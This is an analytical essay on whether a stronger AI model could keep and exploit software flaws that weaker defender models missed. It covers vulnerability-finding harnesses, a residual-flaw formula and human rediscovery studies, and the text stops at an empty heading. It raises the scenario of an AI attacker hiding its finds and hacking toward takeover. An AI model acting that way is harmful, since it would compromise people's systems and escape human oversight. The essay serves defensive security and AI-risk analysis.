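# Can a Stronger AI Exploit Software Flaws That Weaker Defender AIs Miss?

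## What would it mean for a stronger AI to find flaws that its rivals missed?

Some software mistakes let an outsider do things that the software should forbid, such as reading another person's files or taking over the whole machine. AI systems have become good at finding these mistakes. People who repair software use these systems, and people who attack it can use them too. Can the strongest system still find a way into software that somewhat weaker systems have already searched and repaired?

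Suppose a web browser's developers run the best AI model they can get over its source code (the text of the program as programmers write it) and fix everything the model reports. Some weeks later, a somewhat stronger model searches the same code. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, did roughly this in the first months of 2026, first with Claude Opus 4.6 and then with the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Both models worked for the defenders. If the stronger one instead worked for an attacker, or was itself the attacker, and kept the flaws it found secret, how much would be left for it to find, and would that be enough to break in?

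### Flaws, exploits and patches

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a defect in software or its setup that an attacker can use to do something forbidden. Many serious flaws are memory errors. Browsers and operating systems are written largely in C and C++, which let a program work directly on numbered places in the computer's memory and do not stop it from writing to the wrong place.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory error that had been in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, for sixteen years. The common H.264 video format divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The table's entries are 16-bit numbers, and FFmpeg uses the highest possible value, 65,535, to mean that a block belongs to no slice. Real video has only a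 handful of slices per frame, so this causes no problems. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, and because counting starts at zero, the last slice is numbered 65,535. When the decoder checks whether a block in that slice has a neighbour in the same slice, it can find 65,535 in the entry for a neighbour that doesn't exist, treat the two numbers as a match, and write outside the memory it is allowed to use.

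Until somebody told FFmpeg's maintainers, this was a zero-day, a flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix. A patch is a corrected version of the code that users have to install. Once the flaw is public, it becomes an n-day, and it stays open on every unpatched machine. Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that publishing a patch also helps attackers, because they can work backwards from the correction to the flaw.

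An AI that knows of a flaw may still be unable to use it. It also needs an exploit, which is a program or input that turns the flaw into a working attack. The FFmpeg flaw, for example, lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes. This crashes the program, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to do anything more with the flaw.

Browsers add further obstacles. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few rights, so an attacker who takes over the code that draws a page controls little beyond the sandbox. Escaping it takes another flaw, and usually a way round the operating system's own protections. An exploit chain is a sequence of exploits that each get past one layer. Security engineers call this layering defence in depth.

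### How an AI searches for flaws

The method that Carlini and colleagues used at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is surprisingly plain. They put the program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection, start an AI agent there, and ask it in a paragraph of text to find a security flaw. The tools, instructions and checking steps around the model form its harness. Mozilla built a harness of its own for Firefox on top of its existing testing machinery. Put together, the two accounts give these steps:

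1. Choose a file. A model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that takes raw data from the internet and parses it might get a 5. Agents start with the highest-rated files, each on a different one, so that they don't report the same flaw hundreds of times.
2. Form a hypothesis. The agent reads the code and looks for something that could go wrong, for example a counter that can outgrow the table it refers to.
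3. Build and run a test case. The agent writes an input that ought to trigger the error and runs the real program on it. If nothing happens, it revises the input or the hypothesis and tries again, sometimes with a debugger.
4. Confirm. For memory errors there is a tool, AddressSanitizer, that detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't, so a false alarm is rare. A second agent then receives the report and has to say whether the flaw is real and interesting, which weeds out problems that would affect almost nobody.
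5. Remove duplicates, both among the new reports and against the flaws that developers already know about.
6. Report. Developers rate the severity and fix the flaw. Anthropic, which sent Mozilla a batch of reports from Opus 4.6, learned that the Firefox team's trust depended on minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations and proposed patches.

Other harnesses work differently. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, searched the code of a web service, where memory errors are not the main worry. Their harness picks out candidate files by fast pattern matching, without a model, and then has each model re-examine its own findings in a fresh session. They also had to group reports by root cause, since two models can describe the same flaw in different words. The same problem arises when counting how many flaws two models have in common. *Where AI Vulnerability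 Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) covers a range of open-source scanners, some of which build their own map of which function calls which, some of which run an older analysis engine, and some of which are little more than a model with access to the files.

A defender's AI can miss a flaw because nobody had it read the right file. It can also read the file but fail to flag the right line, or flag the line but fail to build a test that proves the flaw is real. Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that it can even find a real flaw and then reject it when checking its own findings. A stronger model should be better at flagging the right line and building the test. But it has no special advantage on files the defenders never searched, and a defender with a weaker model can fix that by searching more files. So when a stronger AI finds a flaw that defenders missed, its strength may not be the reason.

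Before this, defenders had two main ways to find flaws. One is fuzzing, in which researchers feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Once a fuzzer is running, it needs no understanding of the code, and fuzzing has found a great many flaws. But somebody has to set it up for each part of a program, and Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* acknowledges that some parts of the browser are much harder to fuzz than others. FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet fuzzing missed the slice flaw, presumably because a generated video almost never has 65,536 slices in one frame.

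In the older method, an expert reads the code and reasons about it. Experts find flaws that fuzzers can't, but they are few and slow, and they missed the slice flaw too. An AI agent reads and reasons somewhat as an expert does, then tests its guesses by running the program. Its owner can run thousands of copies at once.

### Why it matters how close the rivals are

The question matters because it bears on a general argument about AI progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected progress to be gradual, so that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one with almost the same military value. If so, no system is ever far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), who disputes the conclusion in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrases it as the belief that there will always be other AIs "only slightly less powerful" and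 that coalitions will counterbalance the front-runner. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* makes a similar claim about supervision, that each new AI will be only slightly better than the AIs people use to monitor it. Applied to software, the argument is that before a leading model could hack its way to power, near-peer models (the somewhat weaker ones in defenders' hands) would have scanned and repaired the systems it needs to break into. A takeover involves much more than hacking, but the argument should be especially strong for software, because defenders can search their own code before an attack. If near-peer models can't keep up even there, the general argument looks weaker.

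### The two answers

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the defenders win. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which one AI becomes strong enough to dispose of humanity. He grants that a superintelligent bug finder would find lots of bugs if only the attacker had it. But if comparable tools are openly available, he argues, developers will run them before release and remove the bugs before any attacker sees the program. He expects two kinds of flaw to survive: those that arise because people's intentions are hard to pin down, and those in components where security isn't critical. He thinks neither would help an attacker take full control of the systems that keep people alive.

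Mozilla reached a similar view from practice. It argues that programmers build software like Firefox in modules so that other humans can reason about it, which limits its complexity, so "the defects are finite" and a good enough searcher can find them all. Mozilla adds that AI-written code might one day outgrow human comprehension. Carlini and colleagues compare AI to fuzzers, which did help attackers, as people had feared, but are now a standard part of defence. They expect AI to follow the same course in the long run, after a transition that could be rough.

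This optimism rests on a subtraction, which Chauvin states most clearly. An attacker's arsenal consists of the flaws it has found minus those the defenders have also found. In the past, each side searched only a small part of the world's code, so they seldom found the same flaw and attackers kept nearly all of theirs. If defenders can search almost everywhere, they will find more of the same flaws and leave attackers with fewer. For example, if an attacker finds a hundred flaws in a program and the defenders have already fixed ninety-seven of them, the three left over are the residual flaws.

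The other side disputes that three is a small number. An attacker, in Mozilla's words, needs only "one chink in the armor". *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, because defenders must secure many weak points while an attacker has to succeed only once. On this view, it hardly matters whether defenders remove 90 or 99 per cent of the flaws as long as a usable one remains, and the strongest AI is the one most likely to find it.

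Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, fears that defenders whose AIs lag by six months would lose, perhaps because the stronger system thinks of a strategy they didn't. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, doubts that people will build the defensive systems in time. Chauvin considers it reasonable, though he leans against it, that every new generation of models will keep discovering more elaborate flaws. If so, this year's models would always find flaws in software that last year's models had cleaned.

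An attacker needs several flaws that work together, not just one, to break into a well-protected browser like Firefox. Defenders can stop the attack by fixing any one of those flaws, unless the attacker has another to replace it. But the fact that a program has a finite number of defects doesn't help defenders much if there are more than anyone can fix before the next release adds new ones.

### What decides between them

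The size of a leading model's private supply of flaws depends on how much its findings overlap with those of near-peer models. If it finds what they find plus a little extra, the supply is small. If different models tend to notice different things, the supply could be large even when the capability margin, the difference in skill between them, is slight. Chauvin guesses that an attacker and a defender who point the same model at the same code would find much the same flaws. He also notes that attackers already try to avoid such overlap by concentrating on code they know nobody fuzzes.

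The number of runs matters because these searches involve luck. Carlini and colleagues ran agents on the code of the operating system OpenBSD about a thousand times, with no way to tell in advance which run would succeed. A defender with a weaker model might catch up by running it more often, but only on flaws that the model has some chance of finding.

The stronger AI's advantage might instead come from skill at exploiting flaws. Both sides could know of the same defect, but the defenders might mistake it for a harmless crash while the attacker turns it into a working exploit. Mozilla guards against this by assuming that certain kinds of memory error are exploitable with enough effort, and fixing them without waiting for proof. A project with two volunteers may not be able to do the same.

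Attackers also have ways in that a scan of source code can't prevent, such as a stolen password or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. Chauvin treats intrusion into a live network as a separate skill from writing exploits, and thinks it may remain a problem long after flaws in code have become scarce. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security writer Bruce Schneier lists AI's ability to find flaws in programs whose source code is secret as his first unknown, and believes the tools will soon need only a copy of the shipped product.

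Even after defenders find a flaw, machines remain vulnerable until they are patched. Chauvin observes that many industrial and household devices rarely get updates, and that some older ones cannot be updated at all. An attacker who only wants to target those devices doesn't need zero-days, because they can wait for a patch and use it to work out the flaw.

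## How can a difference in bug-finding skill be turned into a number of missed flaws?

Chauvin subtracts the flaws the defenders find from the flaws the attacker finds, which is easy once both lists exist. Before the search, we can estimate how many flaws the attacker will have left if we know how likely each side is to find each flaw.

### The formula

An AI that searches a program doesn't find the same flaws every time. Suppose the defender's model finds a particular flaw in one run out of twenty. The chance of finding it per run, p, is 0.05, so the chance of missing it is 1 − p, or 0.95. The chance of missing it twice in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, about 0.90, and the chance of missing it in all of n runs is (1 − p)^n. After 200 runs this is about 0.00004, so the defender has almost certainly found the flaw.

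Now let q be the attacker's chance of finding the same flaw in one run, and k the number of runs the attacker makes. The attacker misses the flaw every time with chance (1 − q)^k, and so finds it at least once with chance 1 − (1 − q)^k. A residual flaw is one that the defender misses and the attacker finds, so we multiply the two chances and add up the results for all the flaws in the program:

R = Σ (1 − p)^n × (1 − (1 − q)^k)

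Σ means "add up over every flaw". Each flaw has its own p and q, while n and k are the same for all flaws. R is the expected number of residual flaws, meaning the average if the two sides replayed the contest many times.

Multiplying chances like this assumes that the runs are independent, so missing a flaw in one run doesn't change the odds that the defender or the attacker finds it in another. The flaws don't have to be independent of each other, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The formula also assumes that both sides search the same code, that the defender correctly fixes everything it finds before the attack, and that p and q stay fixed.

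The value of p may not stay fixed. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files containing between one and nine flaws. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, found 91 per cent of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 39 per cent in files with nine. The models tended to stop after reporting a few. If newer agents do the same, a defender who fixes the first flaws found and then searches again should do better than the formula predicts.

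### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A program has 1,000 flaws, of which 900 are easy to find, 90 are hard and 10 are very hard. The attacker's model is better at finding all three kinds, and the defender's model cannot find the very hard ones.

| Kind of flaw | Number | Defender's p | Attacker's q | Residual flaws: 200 runs each | Residual flaws: 2,000 defender runs, 200 attacker runs | Residual flaws: 2,000 runs each |
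|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 90 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 52.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Very hard | 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| All | 1,000 | | | about 56 | about 5 | about 11 |

The chance that the defender misses a given hard flaw in all 200 runs is 0.998^200, or 0.67. The chance that the attacker finds it at least once is 1 − 0.99^200, or 0.87. Multiplying the two gives a 0.58 chance that the attacker finds the flaw and the defender misses it. Across 90 such flaws, that comes to about 52, which is the source of the 52.2 figure.

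After 200 runs each, nearly all the flaws that only the attacker has found are ones the defender could have found with more runs. If the defender makes 2,000 runs, it finds almost all of these. More runs don't help it find the very hard flaws, because p is 0 for them. If the attacker also makes 2,000 runs, it finds nearly all ten of those.

For small chances, the number of defender runs needed to match one attacker run is roughly q divided by p. That is about two for the easy flaws and five for the hard ones, so 1,000 defender runs do as well on hard flaws as 200 attacker runs. For the very hard flaws, no number of defender runs is enough. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how many benchmark problems models solve as they get more attempts, and found that models from one family have similar curves, shifted sideways. This pattern would appear if a weaker model needed a fixed multiple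 of the stronger one's attempts. But the curves describe whole sets of problems, and two models can solve the same number of problems without solving the same ones.

Part of the residual comes from chance rather than skill. Suppose the defender has the same model as the attacker, and each side makes 200 runs. About 13 residual flaws remain, because the two sides happen to find different flaws. With 2,000 runs each, the expected number drops to 0.2. Chauvin guessed that an attacker and a defender with the same model would find much the same flaws. On these numbers, he is right only if both sides run the model enough times.

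With a residual of 5 flaws out of 1,000, the attacker in the middle scenario still has a better than 99 per cent chance of holding at least one, if the finds are independent from flaw to flaw. Unlimited defender runs would only reduce that chance to 98 per cent, because of the very hard flaws. This is no comfort if a single flaw is enough for an attack, but the defender's position looks much better if the attacker needs several flaws that fit together.

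### Why an average score hides the hard flaws

A benchmark would probably report each model's average success rate. Averaged over all 1,000 flaws, the defender's model finds a given flaw in 4.5 per cent of runs and the attacker's in 9.1 per cent, so the attacker's model looks about twice as good. But putting these averages into the formula treats every flaw as equally hard to find. For 200 runs each, that gives a residual of 0.1 flaws instead of the correct 56.

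Scores for the whole search are hardly more helpful, because nearly all the flaws that matter for the attack are among the hundred that barely affect the score. After 200 runs each, the defender has found about 930 of the flaws (93 per cent) and the attacker about 981 (98 per cent), so their scores are close.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains this mathematically. On any single problem, each extra attempt cuts the chance of failing every time by the same factor, so that chance falls exponentially. The average over many problems can fall far more slowly, as a power law, if enough of the problems have success rates close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes the share of problems solved within k attempts as 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], where E is the average over all problems. The term (1 − p)^k is the defender's half of the residual formula. In the invented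 program, the defender has missed 419 flaws after 20 runs, 70 after 200, 12 after 2,000 and 10 after 20,000.

### Why runs of one model are correlated

Runs can be independent for each particular flaw and still be correlated for a flaw picked at random, as Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*.

Suppose a program has two flaws, and a method misses the first with chance 0.1 and the second with chance 0.9. Two runs both miss the first flaw with chance 0.01 and the second with chance 0.81, so they both miss a randomly picked flaw with chance 0.41. This is higher than the 0.25 we would get by squaring the average miss chance of 0.5, because a miss in the first run is evidence that the flaw is the hard one, which the second run is likely to miss too.

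In general, the chance of a double miss exceeds the naive prediction by the variance of the miss chances across flaws. A variance can't be negative, so repeating one method never does better than the naive prediction, and only matches it if every flaw is equally hard to find. In a dissertation on measuring software security, Ozment criticised models of vulnerability discovery for relying on the untested assumption that discoveries are independent.

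In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) extend the argument to language models. They replace p with an average success rate, s, and prove that the textbook curve 1 − (1 − s)^n is an upper limit on the share of problems a model solves at least once. Problems the model can never solve cap that share. In published logs of repeated attempts, they find almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem, so the correlation came from the spread in difficulty. This suits the residual formula, which accounts for that spread by giving each flaw its own p.

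Runs in a search for flaws could be correlated in ways that benchmark runs aren't, though. If the harness ranks a file so low that no agent opens it, all 200 runs miss any flaws in it. The defender's p for those flaws is zero, even if its model would have recognised them at once.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, gave each model the same scan five times and compared the reports with a list from Snyk's own scanner. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched the list, 134 appeared in all five runs, so p must be close to 1 for most of these flaws, and running the model again adds little. Nearly half of the reports that didn't match the list appeared in only one run. Some of these may be real flaws with a low p, but a list made by an automated scanner can't separate them from false alarms, and it is probably skewed towards flaws that are easy to spot.

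### Nested and complementary finds

Suppose an attacker finds 100 flaws in a program and the defenders find 95. The number of residual flaws, those the attacker finds and the defenders miss, depends on how much the two sets overlap. If the finds are nested, the attacker finds everything the defenders do, which leaves five residual flaws. If the finds are complementary, each side finds some flaws that the other misses. The two might share only 70, which leaves 30 residual flaws and another 25 that only the defenders found.

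A small lead in capability guarantees few missed flaws only if the models' finds are nested, meaning that the stronger model finds every flaw the weaker one does. An attacker with a weaker model than the defenders' would then find nothing they had missed. If each model instead finds some flaws that the other misses, even an attacker with the weaker model can find flaws that the defenders haven't.

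Littlewood and colleagues analysed a railway experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in a simulated signalling program. Some checked the code by reading it, and others tested the running program. On the second of the two programs, checkers missed 44 per cent of the faults on average and testers missed 49 per cent, but the two groups tended to miss different faults. One fault was missed by 15 per cent of the checkers and 94 per cent of the testers, while another was missed by 81 per cent of the checkers and 28 per cent of the testers.

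If the defender and the attacker are both checkers, the figures imply that, of the eight faults in this program, the attacker will find about 1.5 that the defender missed. If the attacker is a tester instead, the number rises to about 2.1. Testing is less effective than checking, but a tester finds more of the faults that a checker missed because the method is different.

Defenders can use the same effect. Two checkers one after the other would leave 25 per cent of the faults and two testers 33 per cent, but one of each would leave only 18 per cent. For AI models, (1 − p)^n in the formula becomes a product of one such term for each model the defenders use. In the invented program, 2,000 defender runs left about 5 flaws. If the defenders give half of those runs to a second model, which cannot find ten of the hard flaws but finds each very hard one with chance 0.002 per run, the expected number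 left falls to about 3, although neither model is better than the attacker's on any flaw.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI models often give the same wrong answer to test questions. Two related Llama models gave the same answer in 97 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, and more accurate models tended to be more alike in their errors. If searching for flaws works the same way, a strong attacker will miss many of the same flaws as the defenders, and flaws that both sides miss don't count as residual flaws. This is weak evidence about flaws, though, because choosing the same wrong answer is different from overlooking the same line of code.

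### How to measure overlap

The Jaccard index is the number of flaws that two searches share, divided by the number of different flaws they found between them. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. In the example with 100 and 95 finds, the nested case gives 95 / 100, or 0.95. The complementary case has 125 different flaws, which gives 70 / 125, or 0.56. Even two runs of the same model can differ a lot. Galea Curmi and Wilde got values from 0.35 to 0.83 for such runs, depending on the model.

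A high index can be misleading when most flaws are easy. In the 1,000-flaw program with 200 runs each, the index is about 0.94, even though the attacker holds 56 residual flaws. Without the easy flaws, it drops to 0.30. The index also treats flaws that only the attacker has the same as flaws that only the defender has. To count residual flaws, we need to know what share of the flaws found by the attacker the defenders also found.

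Neither number covers the flaws that both searches missed. For this there is a method from wildlife biology, capture–recapture, which Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested on defects in software documents. A biologist catches some animals, marks them, lets them go and later catches a second batch. If half the second batch has marks, the first catch was probably about half the population. With n1 animals in the first catch, n2 in the second and m in both, the estimate of the whole population is

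N = n1 × n2 / m

If one model finds 40 flaws, a second finds 50, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100 flaws. The models have found 70 different flaws between them, so about 30 should still be undiscovered. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, recommends adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result. The correction lowers the estimate only to 99 here, but has a larger effect when the overlap is small. In his example of frogs in a pond, with catches of 41 and 62 and six frogs in both, the estimate falls from about 424 to 377.

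Geer suggested applying the method to zero-days by hiring at least three independent teams to attack the same software. He also warned that the formula assumes all flaws are equally easy to find, when some are easier than others. Easy flaws tend to appear on both lists, which makes m large. Because the formula divides by m, the estimate comes out too low.

The 1,000-flaw program is a bad case of this. After 200 runs each, the defender has found about 930 flaws and the attacker about 981, including 926 that both found. The formula estimates a total of about 985. The two sides have already found about that many between them, so the estimate implies that none are left, although about 15 remain.

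Geer cites a remedy from earlier work on design reviews, which is to sort the flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimate each group separately. This works for the hard flaws. The defender has found about 30 and the attacker 78, with 26 in common, so the estimate is 30 × 78 / 26 = 90, which is the true number. The method fails for the very hard flaws because the defender has found none, so the overlap, m, is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Also, in real software, nobody could tell which flaws belong in that group.

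The estimates also tended to be too low with real inspectors. Briand and colleagues tested the method on data from NASA software professionals, who inspected requirements documents with a known number of defects, such as a cash machine specification that contained 29. They found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and they recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and they proposed a correction based on experience.

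The error can go the other way if the searchers specialise. If a checker and a tester each find what the other misses, m will be small and the formula will overestimate the total. So a defender who compares two similar models should treat N as a minimum, but one who compares two very different tools can't be sure that N is even a minimum. Neither defender can compare its list with the attacker's. Geer made the same complaint about human flaw-finders, because the most skilled ones keep quiet about what they find.

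## How often do independent human researchers find the same flaw?

Human researchers were independently finding the same flaws long before AI models were used to look for them, and some kept records. These records show how quickly defenders used to find flaws that an attacker had kept secret. The usual measure is the rediscovery rate, the share of flaws found by one party that another finds independently within a stated time.

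Most of the data comes from a debate over whether the US government should keep zero-days secret for spying and police work or report them to the software's maker. Keeping one secret is riskier if criminals or other governments are likely to find the same flaw. In 2017, two groups of researchers tried to measure how likely that is. One estimated about 6 per cent a year, while the other estimated 11 to 22 per cent for three of the four products it studied, with most rediscoveries in the first month or so.

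### An attacker's secret stockpile

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the US policy research organisation RAND, examines a real stockpile of exploits. The data came from a group of exploit developers, identified only by the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The data covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and leaves out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. It records when BUSBY found a flaw, when it had a working exploit, and when an outsider made the flaw public, if anyone did.

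Over the whole 14 years, outsiders found and disclosed about 40 per cent of the stockpile. But a group that holds exploits would regularly throw out the dead ones, so Ablon and Bogart also split the period into years, removed the exploits that had died in each year, and calculated what share of the stock they made up. The median share was 5.76 per cent for one-year periods and 0.87 per cent for 90-day periods.

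They also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before somebody else discloses the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years and a quarter more than 9.5. Many exploits were still secret when the data ended, so the average depends on a fitted curve, which assumes the risk of discovery is the same every year.

If the yearly risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years means that outsiders find about 13.5 per cent of the surviving exploits each year, more than twice the median of 5.76 per cent. Part of the gap probably arises because the two figures cover different exploits. The average life comes from 127 exploits, excluding those in code that its makers had rewritten or abandoned, while the yearly rate comes from 192. A median also gives little weight to a few years with many rediscoveries, and the yearly rates varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage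 points. A safer estimate is that BUSBY lost between 6 and 14 per cent of its exploits a year to rediscovery.

BUSBY could typically expect to use an exploit for years, but building a fully working one took a median of only 22 days once it had found a usable flaw. For 71 per cent of exploits, it took a month or less. This doesn't count the search for the flaw, which exploit developers said usually takes longer.

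Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because programmers change the code for other reasons and remove the flaw without noticing it. An attacker's supply of working exploits therefore shrinks faster than the rediscovery rate suggests, at least in software that changes often.

### Two reports of the same bug

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used public records and some of Google's internal ones. They looked at flaws reported in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system, and OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relies on. They included only flaws that developers had rated high or critical, plus medium ones for OpenSSL. Their rediscovery rate is the share of these flaws that at least two parties reported independently, so further reports of the same flaw don't raise it.

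The first version of the study, which Herr and colleagues published in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws. They reported that other people rediscovered 12.57 per cent of Chrome flaws within 60 days, and that the rate for all four products together reached 19.6 per cent in 2016. News coverage and critics cited numbers like these, which were too high.

The trouble lay in Chrome's bug tracker. A blog post, *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017), quotes the original rule, under which a record was a duplicate if developers had merged it with another. This gave 468 records with duplicates out of 3,397, or 13.8 per cent. But some of the merged reports came from the same person, and others from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, which had reported the same bug twice. Herr and colleagues then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand, and published new figures in October:

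| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate report | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The highest rate for any single year fell from 19.6 to 16.3 per cent. For Chrome, the revised rate is 6.9 per cent after one month and 9.5 per cent after three, so the earlier 60-day figure no longer holds. Between the original and revised estimates, Herr, Ablon and colleagues presented a Chrome rate of only 6.2 per cent at the Black Hat security conference. The Chrome estimate therefore went from about 14 per cent to 6 and then to 11 within a few months, mainly because the researchers changed which records they counted.

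### Why the two rates differ

RAND started with flaws that a skilled team had found and kept secret, and measured how often the public later found them too. Herr and colleagues started with reported flaws and measured how often somebody else reported them. People who report flaws to the same company tend to look in similar places, often for the same rewards. BUSBY only kept flaws it could turn into working exploits, and these may be harder to find than the average reported bug. Figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for other firms, support this. Researchers there rediscovered 16.9 per cent of flaws in the most severe category, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent in the next two.

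The time windows also differ. Almost nobody reports a flaw again once it is public and has a patch, so Herr and colleagues could only see duplicates that arrived before then. One person connected with OpenSSL told them this window might be as short as seven days. RAND could follow a secret flaw for years. The shorter window should have made Herr and colleagues' rates lower than RAND's, but they were higher.

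The 90-day rates, 9.5 per cent for Chrome and 0.87 per cent for BUSBY, measure different things. The Chrome rate covers the first three months after a flaw's first report, whereas BUSBY's is the share of its whole stock, including old exploits, that died in a typical three-month period. Ablon and Bogart noticed that when outsiders did find a flaw, it was often within the first year, so a count of BUSBY's newest flaws alone would probably have given a higher rate.

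The type of software might also explain some of the difference, since Herr and colleagues studied mostly open-source code, while about 60 per cent of BUSBY's exploits were for closed systems, mainly Microsoft's. However, Ablon and Bogart found that exploits for open and closed code survived almost equally well. So few exploits in their data died that they could have missed a modest difference.

Recorded rates can be too low or too high. In 2014 two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could leak a website's private keys, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only one of them, so OpenSSL's 3.5 per cent rate is probably too low. But researchers also watch each other's work, so some duplicates aren't independent. Experienced exploit developers told RAND that they can often find a bug once they get a hint that a particular piece of code contains one.

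### Objections to the RAND figures

Jason Healey, who studies government use of zero-days at Columbia University, told The Intercept that RAND's comparison was "the wrong way to talk about it". The worry about secret stockpiles is that another government or a criminal group holds the same flaws, and neither publishes what it finds. Healey wanted RAND to compare BUSBY's exploits with those of other sellers. He argued that people who look for flaws to earn rewards have fewer resources than people who look for flaws to use as weapons, and that the two groups look for different flaws.

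Ablon and Bogart had conceded much of this. They couldn't get a second stockpile, and they said their assumption that publicly found flaws resemble an adversary's was weak. They didn't know whether it would make them overestimate or underestimate the overlap between two attackers. Attackers might find more of the same flaws because they use similar methods, but they might also stop after finding a few in each target and rarely pick the same ones.

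The little evidence from real government stockpiles hardly settles how often flaws are rediscovered. Herr and colleagues mention a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, in which one of five serious flaws had already been found elsewhere. That would be a rate of 20 per cent, but nobody knows how well those five represent the agency's other flaws. In July, they had also suggested that rediscovery of the agency's flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but they dropped this from the October version.

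Healey is right about the government's decision. But overlap with other attackers doesn't matter much for estimating how much of an attacker's supply of flaws defenders will remove, because other attackers don't fix the flaws they find. RAND's comparison of a private stockpile with public finds is much closer to what we need, and it is the only such comparison here.

Risk Based Security, a company that compiles a database of flaws, criticised the RAND study in an article on the website of Flashpoint, a security firm. It made three main complaints:

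- Nobody outside can check the results, because the data is secret. Herr and colleagues made the same complaint, and it is a fair one.
- A rate that ranges from under 1 per cent to 40 per cent isn't credible. This is a weak objection, because the low figure is for 90 days and the high one for 14 years. Ablon and Bogart had warned in their report that people could "prove" almost anything about rediscovery by leaving out the time period.
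- RAND probably knew when an outsider's discovery became public but not when the outsider made it. If so, outsiders found some flaws earlier than the 6.9-year average suggests.

RAND describes BUSBY as a group that finds flaws and writes exploits itself. The article's criticism also mistakenly assumes that BUSBY was a defender who had caught these exploits in attacks on its own network. Risk Based Security built its own list from the people Microsoft had thanked in its security bulletins, and found one flaw with nine separate discoverers. It offered the list only to show how easily the choice of data can bias the answer.

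### Earlier and later counts

In 2004 Eric Rescorla argued that a program's supply of flaws is effectively endless during its lifetime, so an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw as a well-meaning researcher. If he was right, finding and publishing flaws mostly helps attackers. Ozment disputed this in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). He counted how often Microsoft credited more than one discoverer in its bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Herr and colleagues give his result as just under 8 per cent in one place and 6.84 per cent in another. The true rate could be lower, because some of the people credited may have worked together, or higher, because the bulletins could only capture finds from the short time before a patch.

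In 2013 Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner studied bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, for Chrome and Firefox. CERT/CC, which coordinates the reporting of flaws, cites their finding that 15 of 668 Chrome flaws, or 2.25 per cent, had more than one independent discoverer. Herr and colleagues cite a mean rate of 4.6 per cent from the same paper. Both figures are less than half the 10.8 per cent that Herr and colleagues later found for Chrome.

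*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws are to find in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. This is sensible because duplicates are most likely for flaws that many people can spot. An average rediscovery rate therefore hides the differences between easy and hard flaws, just as an average benchmark score does.

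### A low rate may only mean that few people looked

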